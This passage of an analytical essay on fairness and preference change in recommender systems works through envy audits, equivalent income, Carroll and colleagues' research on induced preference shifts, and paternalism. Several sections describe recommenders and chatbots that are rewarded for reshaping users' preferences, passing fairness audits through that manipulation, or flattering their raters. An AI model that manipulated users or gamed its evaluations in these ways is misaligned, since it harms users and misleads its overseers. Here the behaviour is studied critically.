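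Later work has extended the idea. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes three ways to summarise envy: its average over pairs of users, the average of each user's largest envy, and the share of users whose largest envy exceeds a threshold. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026) argues that no existing measure accounts for both how similar two users are and how much the quality of their recommendations differs. Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025), in *Envious Explore and Exploit*, study the envy that arises when later users benefit from what a system learned by experimenting on earlier ones. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) covers services that match people with each other. It requires that nobody on either side envy another person's opportunities,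 which may reduce the number of matches.

AI systems may also apply the test themselves when they advise on dividing resources. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), most of the language models tested rated envy-free allocations as fair significantly more often than people did. They rated allocations that met only weaker standards as fair less often than people did.

Do and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed during an audit, which they think reasonable if significant changes take weeks. They leave changing preferences to future work. But an audit short enough for this assumption to hold will miss any gradual change that happened before it began.

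### Passing without giving anyone anything

Suppose an app that recommends ways to spend the evening mostly shows Ana social events and Bea paid work, which leads to their bundles of (12, 1) and (20, 0.5). While Bea's weight on company is 1, an audit finds that she would rather have Ana's recommendations. The app's developer could respond by showing her more events. It could instead show her videos about the pleasures of self-reliance until her weight on company falls below about 0.74, and the next audit would find no envy.

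An app that scores fairness by the lowest equivalent income can raise its score even more by changing Bea's preferences. The table assumes the app can also move income between the two women.

| What the app does | Lowest equivalent income | Bea's bundle | Bea's score by her original weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | (20, 0.5) | 10 |
| Moves 1.33 from Ana to Bea | 10.67 | (21.33, 0.5) | 10.67 |
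| Lowers Bea's weight to 1/2 | 12 | (20, 0.5) | 10 |
| Lowers it to 1/2 and moves 1.25 from Bea to Ana | 13.25 | (18.75, 0.5) | 9.4 |
| Lowers it to 0 and moves 4 from Bea to Ana | 16 | (16, 0.5) | 8 |

The best transfer that leaves preferences unchanged raises the fairness score by 0.67. Halving the weight Bea gives to company raises it by 2 without giving anyone anything. The highest score comes from making Bea indifferent to company and then taking a fifth of her income, which leaves her worse off by her original preferences.

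### Why training can reward influence

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain why training a recommender for engagement can reward it for changing what users want. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more content is available for them. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement can gain by moving people towards those tastes, even if it loses some clicks at first. The usual measures of engagement don't account for the change itself, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well if the user stayed engaged.

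Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose tastes they represented as directions on a circle. All the users started near the same point. Users whose tastes moved into either of two other regions chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences.

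Carroll and colleagues found that a recommender trained over a long horizon drove users away from their original tastes and concentrated them in one region. One trained only on each user's next choice had a similar but much weaker effect. They then added two terms to the training objective, one rewarding choices that were also good by users' initial preferences and the other rewarding choices that were good by their "natural" preferences. Ideally, natural preferences would be those of a user who knew all the available content and fully controlled how their tastes developed. Carroll and colleagues approximated them with the preferences users would develop if the recommender showed items at random.

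| Training | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unrestricted long-horizon system scored best when judged by users' current preferences, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The added terms reduced the score under current preferences by about 30% and greatly improved the other two scores. That improvement is partly a result of the training having rewarded the same quantities that the researchers used for evaluation.

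A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on a model of users learned from past behaviour. The restricted system still ranked above the unrestricted one under the learned model, but the model overestimated the unrestricted system's total over the three measures, at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. They also designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from influencing users. It therefore shows that long-horizon training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so among real users.

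A designer could add a similar term to the fairness score in Bea's case by adding the lowest equivalent income at her original weight to the lowest at her current weight. Counting the two equally would not be enough, because the honest transfer scores 10.67 + 10.67 = 21.33, while lowering her weight to 0 and taking 4 from her scores 16 + 8 = 24. Manipulation stops raising the score only when the income at her original weight counts at least twice as much as the income at her current weight. If it counts for less, the worst option in the table can still score highest.

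### Which preferences a system should serve

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight possible objectives for AI systems whose users' preferences can change. In its model, each reward function represents what a person might want at some time, and the system's actions affect both the person's circumstances and which reward function they have next.

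Suppose Bea starts with Ana's bundle, (12, 1), and a weight of 1. A chatbot can leave her alone, or it can move her to (20, 0.5), after which her weight falls to 1/2. If nothing else would change her weight, the eight objectives have these results:

| Objective | Preferences used to judge each step | Does the chatbot change Bea? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at that step | Yes, if it plans at least two steps ahead | Later gains can repay the cost of changing her |
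| Final | Hers at the end | Yes | Her earlier preferences count for nothing |
| Initial | Hers at the start | No | Can hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | No | Gives no credit for improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | No | May allow little except inaction |
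| Myopic | Hers now, looking only one step ahead | No | Ignores later harm |
| Privileged | One set chosen by the designers | Depends on the set | Requires a value judgment |
| ParetoUD | Every set she might have, none of which may do worse than under inaction | No | May allow nothing except inaction |

Under the real-time objective, the incentive to influence Bea grows with the horizon. If Bea stays where she is, she scores 12 at every step. If the chatbot moves her, she scores 10 at the first step, by her old weight, but 14.1 at each later step. Over two steps, influencing her gives a total of 24.1, compared with 24 for leaving her alone, and the advantage grows by about 2.1 with each further step. Adding these scores also assumes that the old Bea's and the new Bea's scores share a common scale, which a preference ordering cannot provide.

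*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves a more general version of this result. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best available without it, a system that optimises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change. Short horizons are also unsafe, because they can favour clickbait that gets the next click but erodes a user's trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem.

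The final objective resembles a standard way of training chatbots, in which people read answers and then compare them. A chatbot can do well by persuading or flattering its raters, since only their opinion after reading counts.

Using initial preferences can preserve the effects of deprivation, although it seems to remove the reason to influence anyone. If isolation had halved Bea's weight before the chatbot arrived, the chatbot would favour (20, 0.5) over (12, 1) from then on, even if she later wanted her old life back. A system with this objective can also change a person to satisfy their original wish. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that served his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it.

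The last objective, ParetoUD, keeps only the policies that pass the paper's test of being "unambiguously desirable" and that no other passing policy improves on. Many useful changes to people's preferences would fail the test. For example, changing a patient's unhealthy outlook might be undesirable by the standards of that outlook, but few people would want a therapy chatbot to do nothing for that reason.

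The choice between these objectives can't be purely technical. In another of the paper's examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more conspiracy videos. Most people would favor the original Bob's preferences. But the influence can seem desirable in a different story with exactly the same numbers, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which Bob the system should serve.

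### Who gains from a larger or smaller claim

A system can also increase Bea's claim on other people. If an app raises her weight to 2, her equivalent income falls to 5 and Ana owes her 5.6. The app's owner may gain more from this than Bea does. Suppose the app also sells introductions to new friends and is the only way for Bea to get all the company she wants. After the transfer, she has an income of 25.6 and would pay up to 19.2 for the service. If the app charges her that much, both women end up with all the company they want and an income of 6.4. Of the 19.2 the app collects, 5.6 comes from Ana's transfer and 13.6 from Bea's own money.

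If Bea's weight had stayed at 1, the app could have charged her at most 10.67 after the usual transfer. That would have left her with 10.67 and full company, which is much better than 6.4 whatever weight she puts on company.

Raising a better-off person's weight can also take priority away from someone who needs help more. Carl has the bundle (22, 0.6). If an app raises his weight to 2, his equivalent income falls from 13.2 to 7.9, below Bea's 10 at her original weight. He then has priority over her under leximin, although he has more income and more company.

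Other people gain when Bea's weight falls. At a weight of 1/2, Ana receives 1.25 instead of paying 1.33. Officials can more easily justify cancelling a bus service, and an employer can persuade Bea to work in the evenings for less pay. The company that runs the recommender also gains if regulators judge it by an envy test.

Lowering Bea's weight seems harder to detect than raising it. Bea no longer feels deprived, Ana has no reason to complain, and the audit shows an improvement. Raising the weight gives Ana a reason to object, because she has to pay more, and makes Bea's envy more obvious to an auditor. But a larger claim isn't always a sign of manipulation. A campaign against loneliness that reminds Bea what she has been missing may restore a preference that isolation had suppressed.

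### What recommenders know about welfare

These tests assume that a platform has some idea of what its users prefer. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Researchers commonly describe recommenders as estimating users' preferences and using the estimates to find good items for them. This description serves as a moral justification because it implies that satisfying the estimated preferences makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck think the justification is defective because most of the research has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare, and relies on economic ideas that behavioural science and philosophy have undermined.

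Common practice in the field gives some support to this criticism. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that the usual accuracy measures, such as click rates, rest on the assumption that what users do accurately shows what satisfies them. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, object that treating recommendation as a prediction problem neglects where preferences come from and how easily they change. They favour modelling the interests of everyone affected, including sellers, the platform and society. That would reveal conflicts of interest, but designers would still have to decide which of a user's preferences represent the user's interests.

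An envy audit can have the same problem. If the auditor measures value by clicks, a finding of no envy means only that Bea clicks on her own recommendations about as often as she would on Ana's. She might ignore a club invitation because she is tired or shy, yet still prefer a life with more company to her own. Asking her directly would help, but not if the app had already changed her preferences.

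### The cost of keeping old preferences

One defence against manipulation is to judge people by the preferences they had before they used the system. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to study a related danger, that AI assistants will tie people to their old values while the world changes. In the model, V represents a user's values, M is the assistant's record of them, and E is the set of values that works best in present social conditions. They change as follows:

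dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its record, w is how quickly the user learns from the environment, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record. If E moves at a constant speed, the user ends up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind it. With the paper's default values of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the lag is 20 steps when the assistant exerts no pull (α = 0), 40 when α = 0.1 and 120 when α = 0.5. Raising λ to 0.5 while α = 0.5 reduces the lag from 120 steps to 40, so an assistant that updates quickly does much less harm.

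Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users and their assistants. After a sudden change in social conditions, users took longer to recover when their assistants influenced them more strongly. After an extreme change, users with strongly anchored assistants became stuck with outdated values. They kept relying on the assistants because the assistants still agreed with them, a pattern Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap".

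The effect can spread to institutions that respond to what people value. Suppose institutions adjust to public values as quickly as people learn from their environment. Without any pull from assistants, social conditions change at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. The fraction falls to a third when α equals λ, and to a seventh when α is five times λ. Tomašev and colleagues call the combined slowdown "double stagnation" and suggest that assistants should pull less and update faster whenever a user has fallen far behind.

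However, the assistant would need to know what E is, and the model assumes that moving closer to E makes people better off. If a town became organised around working alone and talking to chatbots, E might include a low weight on spending time with others. Under the model, Bea's loss of interest in other people would then count as successful adaptation. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. The results therefore describe how much worse off people are when they fall behind a change worth following.

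A fairness evaluator can avoid part of this drawback, because keeping Bea's old weight on record does not pull her back towards it. The evaluator could also update the record gradually. Suppose a feed lowers Bea's weight by 0.05 a year, and each year the evaluator closes a fifth of the gap between the recorded weight and her present one. The record will eventually settle about 0.25 above her actual weight, or five years behind it. The full effect on her claim would be delayed by about five years whether a company had manipulated her or she had learned that she likes being alone.

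## Whether correcting preferences is paternalistic

An evaluator who keeps Bea's old weight on record leaves her free to spend her evenings as she likes, but she might still object that someone else is deciding what those evenings are worth. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that any weights that depart from people's own views of their lives are open to the charge of paternalism. Whether the charge is fair depends on what paternalism is and on what officials do with the weights.

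### Definitions of paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not the Dworkin who devised the auction) proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z, or by failing to do it, when three conditions hold:

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X acts without Y's consent.
- X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's good.

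Under the definition that Julian Le Grand developed with Bill New, a government intervention is paternalistic if the government intends it to address a person's failure of judgment and to further that person's own good (Le Grand 2018, *Future Imperfect*). The definition does not mention liberty, so even a subsidy for opera could qualify.

In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) says that on views like Seana Shiffrin's, paternalists substitute their own judgment for another person's because they think theirs is better. Shiffrin calls this an "intrusion into and insult to" the person's agency. Cholbi adds that even an offer can be paternalistic. If officials paid Bea to join a club because they thought her incapable of seeing its value, Shiffrin and Le Grand would consider them paternalists, but Gerald Dworkin might not, since Bea could refuse.

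### Mistakes about means and about ends

Le Grand distinguishes paternalism about means, which accepts a person's ends and corrects mistakes in pursuing them, from paternalism about ends, which replaces the ends. Gerald Dworkin illustrates the difference with two people about to jump from a window. One believes he will float to the ground, and the other believes it is important to be spontaneous. Someone who accepts only paternalism about means may restrain the first person but not the second.

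Correcting Bea's belief that her neighbours are dull would change her judgement about means, while restoring the weight she used to put on company would change her ends. Le Grand argues that evidence can justify only the first kind of correction, because researchers can show that people misjudge how to get what they want but cannot refute a value. He mentions a contrary view, that people can misjudge their ends too.

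The line between means and ends is hard to draw when someone cannot picture the alternative. Le Grand's example is Jane, an 18-year-old who knows the risks of smoking but can hardly imagine being 65 with lung cancer. After years alone, Bea may find it just as hard to imagine a good evening with friends. Le Grand thinks a government can identify Jane's mistake without supposing that she has an inner rational agent. It can observe how much people enjoy smoking and how much they suffer later, and judge from this that smoking will lower Jane's lifetime utility.

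That answers part of Sugden's objection to purified preferences, but it doesn't help an evaluator who uses only preference orderings. To show that Bea is making a similar mistake, officials would have to compare how isolated people feel with how sociable people feel, but satisfaction can adapt to isolation.

A more cautious position, soft paternalism, permits interference only to establish whether a person is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. John Stuart Mill's example is a person about to cross a damaged bridge. If there is no other way to warn him, a soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he does. Officials who took this position would make sure Bea knew what her neighbours were like and, if she still preferred to stay in, accept her answer.

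### Ranking without coercing

On Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism, ranking Bea as badly off isn't paternalistic, because it coerces nobody and only strengthens her claim to resources. If officials use her old weight of 1, Ana owes her 1.33, which Bea can spend however she likes. The transfer interferes with Ana, but for Bea's sake, not Ana's, so it isn't paternalistic towards Ana either.

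The claim that correcting preferences is not paternalistic is less secure if paternalism is mainly an insult. Suppose officials send Bea the money with a letter explaining that they ignored her view because isolation had distorted it. She is richer and no less free, but officials have told her that she is a poor judge of her own life. Cholbi thinks that the intrusion is fundamental and that the insult follows from it. On that view, a ranking that leaves Bea's decisions alone is not paternalistic, even if the letter insults her. Cholbi notes that Cornell appears to treat the insult as fundamental, in which case the letter might be enough for paternalism.

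Correction can also weaken people's claims. If an app has raised Bea's weight from 1 to 2, restoring the old weight cuts what Ana owes her from 5.6 to 1.33. And if Bea's own weight is still 1, a reference weight of 1/2 would make her pay Ana 1.25. Bea could reasonably resent either result, but neither would be paternalistic, because officials would be protecting Ana, not promoting Bea's good. Her complaint would be that they had treated her unfairly in a dispute with Ana.

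### Cash or company

Officials who accept Bea's claim must still decide how to meet it. Decancq and colleagues note that redistributing well-being can mean spending more on health care or education for some groups, as well as transferring income. They add that redistributing income can still be an effective way to make well-being more equal when one of its dimensions, such as health, cannot be transferred between people.

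Suppose officials again have to choose between giving Bea cash and spending the same amount on a programme that gives her all the company she wants. At her present weight of 1/2, she prefers the programme if it costs less than about 8.3. At her old weight of 1, she would prefer it at any cost below 20. The choice of weight therefore matters only when the programme costs between about 8.3 and 20, where officials have to decide between the cash she prefers now and the programme she would prefer at her old weight.

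If officials let Bea choose, they follow her present weight. If they offer only the programme, whether they interfere with her depends partly on whose money they are spending. Gerald Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves money to a sibling to use in that child's interests. The child has no legal claim to the inheritance, so the father does not seem to interfere with the child's liberty. Officials who offer Bea the programme as a gift are in much the same position. But if fairness entitles her to 12, they are withholding something that is already hers. Ranking her as badly off was defended because it strengthens her claim, but a stronger claim also makes it harder to justify choosing the form of help for her.

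Officials could also offer both and make the programme the default. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call this a nudge, because it makes one choice more likely without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's incentives. They argue that some influence of this kind is inevitable, since any way of presenting options favours some of them. But they defend nudges as helping people achieve ends they already hold. If the programme costs 12, it serves an end that Bea no longer holds, so nudging her towards it would be a mild form of paternalism about ends. On Cholbi's account, giving her reasons to join would not be paternalistic, because rational persuasion leaves the decision to her judgment.

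### Why every approach overrides something

Even an evaluator who never interferes with Bea cannot respect everything she might ask for. We can show this with our own adaptation of Fleurbaey's proof about dominance, replacing Carl and Bea with Bea before and after her weight fell.

It starts from two attractive assumptions. One is that a person's present preferences decide which bundles are better for them. The other, neutrality, is that a given bundle is equally good for a person whether or not something has shaped their preferences. An evaluator who accepts both must accept four comparisons:

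1. Before the change, Bea is better off with (12, 1) than with (20, 0.5), because she prefers it.
2. Bea is exactly as well off with (20, 0.5) before the change as after it, by neutrality.
3. After the change, Bea is better off with (20, 0.5) than with (12, 1), because she now prefers it.
4. Bea is exactly as well off with (12, 1) after the change as before it, by neutrality.

Together these imply that Bea with (12, 1) before the change is better off than she is with the same bundle at the same time, which is a contradiction. It arises whether a feed misled her or she discovered that she likes solitude.

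An evaluator can avoid it by setting aside Bea's present preferences. If the evaluator uses a weight of 1 at both times, (12, 1) is always the better bundle and neutrality still holds, but the evaluator contradicts what Bea now thinks.

Another solution is to apply neutrality only at reference bundles, where c = 1, as equivalent income does. It values (12, 1) at 12 both before and after the change, but values (20, 0.5) at 10 before and 14.1 after. The evaluator never contradicts Bea's present ranking, but must conclude that losing interest in company made her better off even though her bundle stayed the same. That is plausible if she discovered that she loves being alone, but much less plausible if she stopped wanting friends because she couldn't afford the bus.

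The evaluator can also leave (12, 1) and (20, 0.5) unranked, on the grounds that Bea's two rankings disagree. But Bea was sure of her ranking both times, so the evaluator would be declining to follow a firm judgment twice. Leaving other pairs unranked would not help, since these four comparisons already produce the contradiction. Brun and Tungodden reach a similar conclusion about Sen's intersection approach.

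| Approach | What the evaluator gives up | What the evaluator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Taking preferences as given | Neutrality, except at reference bundles | Bea's earlier view of how bad her isolation is |
| Reference preferences | Present preferences | Any view that differs from the reference |
| Laundering | Present preferences, if correction changes them | Bea's present view, in favour of one she might hold if better informed |
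| Partial rankings | A ranking wherever her preferences conflict | Her firm judgment at each time |
| Tests of how preferences formed | Present preferences, if they fail | A view that she may still endorse |

Laundering and formation tests avoid the contradiction only when they replace one of Bea's rankings. App Bea passed every test, so both rankings count, and the evaluator must still limit neutrality or leave a comparison undecided. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert's bounds on equivalent income do both.

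### Valuing opportunity instead of preference satisfaction

Sugden avoids the contradiction because he does not rank bundles by how good they are for people. *The opportunity criterion* (Sugden 2004) proposes a version of consumer sovereignty that does not assume coherent preferences. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden explains that each person has an interest in being able to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on when they choose. People can regard their future preferences as their own even if they don't know what these will be, or would not welcome them now. On this view, Bea's old and new preferences are both hers, and neither needs correcting.

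The formal criterion in Sugden (2016), *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, requires that markets clear and that people collectively have the opportunity to make any feasible combination of trades that they might all want. Sugden assumes only that people prefer more money to less, other things being equal. Every competitive equilibrium meets the criterion. A stronger version requires the same opportunity for every group of people. As an economy grows through replication, only competitive prices continue to meet this stronger version.

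However, Sugden says that the criterion is "silent on issues of distribution". It can hold whether people start with equal or very unequal resources, so an economy can meet it even if Poor Bea cannot afford the bus. It therefore can't replace a fairness criterion for deciding what Ana owes Bea, but it could supplement one by letting people use their fair shares without officials inspecting their reasons.

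The economist Christian Schubert objects that Sugden's criterion neglects people who want to restrict their own future choices. If Bea pays for a lock that closes her app at ten, another firm can sell her a way around it at eleven. The lock may therefore work only if the law forbids the second sale. Sugden accepts that some people want such constraints, for instance against addictive products, but thinks these cases are exceptional. They may be less exceptional for apps, since most participants in the screen-time experiment that Brown cites chose to restrict their own future use.

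AI-curated menus raise another difficulty, because a company can leave an option available while making sure that Bea never notices it. In *The market as a public space*, Sugden (2025) argues that consumers often form their preferences while browsing what is on offer. Nineteenth-century price tags helped shoppers do this by showing everyone the same prices, so showing interest in a product would not raise its price. Digital firms can now use someone's behaviour to infer what they would pay, and make an offer only to them. Sugden proposes that offers should be public unless there is good reason not to make them so.

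Suppose an app sells membership in a club that would give Bea all the company she wants. The public price is 5, and with a weight of 1 she would pay up to 10. If the app infers this from her searches and charges her 9, she still joins, but she keeps an income of 11 instead of 15.

A public price doesn't help Bea if the app never shows her the club. Formally, she has the opportunity to join whether the club appears on the first screen or the four-hundredth. But if people form preferences over what they see, she may never form one about the club. *Understanding online choices, preferences and welfare*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, says that the way platforms present options strongly influences users' choices. This makes it harder to infer people's welfare from what they choose. *Taking psychology seriously* criticizes Sugden's criterion more broadly, calling it a step in the right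 direction that takes too little account of psychology. One could extend the presumption for public offers by requiring platforms to give everyone the same searchable list. This would let Bea find the club if she looked for it, but it wouldn't restore her habit of looking.

### Who may correct a preference

Bea has the best claim to correct her own preferences. On both Gerald Dworkin's and Cholbi's accounts, officials would not be acting paternalistically if she consented. She could consent in advance by telling them to keep using her old weight for isolation if she ever stopped minding it. But if she later withdrew that instruction, officials would have to choose between her earlier and present wishes, and Sugden would have them follow her present ones.

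Le Grand suggests that a government could represent the future Jane, who is absent, by offering the present Jane a loan to stop smoking, which the future Jane would repay. Le Grand doesn't count this as paternalism, because the government is arranging a bargain rather than replacing the present Jane's judgment.

A similar bargain could work for Bea. Suppose a club that would give her all the company she wants costs 8 a year. At her present weight, she would pay at most 5.9, so officials lend her about 2.2 towards the first year. If her weight returns to 1, she would pay up to 10 a year, so she could repay the loan over three years and still be glad she joined. If her weight stays at 1/2, officials could cancel the debt so that she would not pay for their mistaken forecast.

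An elected body has a better claim to decide what Ana owes Bea, because both are affected and neither should settle it alone. It could adopt a general rule before anyone knows who will become isolated, for example that a person's earlier weight continues to count for two years. People might accept such a rule as insurance. Gerald Dworkin describes a contractualist view on which paternalism is justified if we would all agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motivation. But a vote for the rule would not prove that the voters had suitable knowledge, especially if the same feeds had influenced most of them.

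Experts can tell Bea what her neighbours are like and how other people fared after rejoining a club, but they have no comparable authority over how much company should matter to her. Cholbi argues that respect for people's rational agency requires some deference even when they exercise it imperfectly. In *Some challenges to the new paternalism*, Le Grand (2020) discusses another objection, that government intervention may fail in ways that damage people's well-being as much as the failures of reasoning it was meant to correct.

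AI systems could both shape preferences and correct them. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. A company that lowers Bea's weight to keep her watching is not being paternalistic, because it isn't acting for her good. An assistant that hides her neighbours' quarrels so she will go out more could be, since withholding information for someone's benefit can also be paternalistic.

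*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues for AI that helps people reach their own judgments instead of steering them by how it designs their choices. Such an assistant could show Bea how her rankings have changed, tell her about the neighbours and leave the decision to her. She could reasonably rely on it in deciding how to live. But if officials used its estimate of Bea's weight to set transfers, Ana would have to pay or receive money because of a judgment she had no part in and might be unable to challenge.
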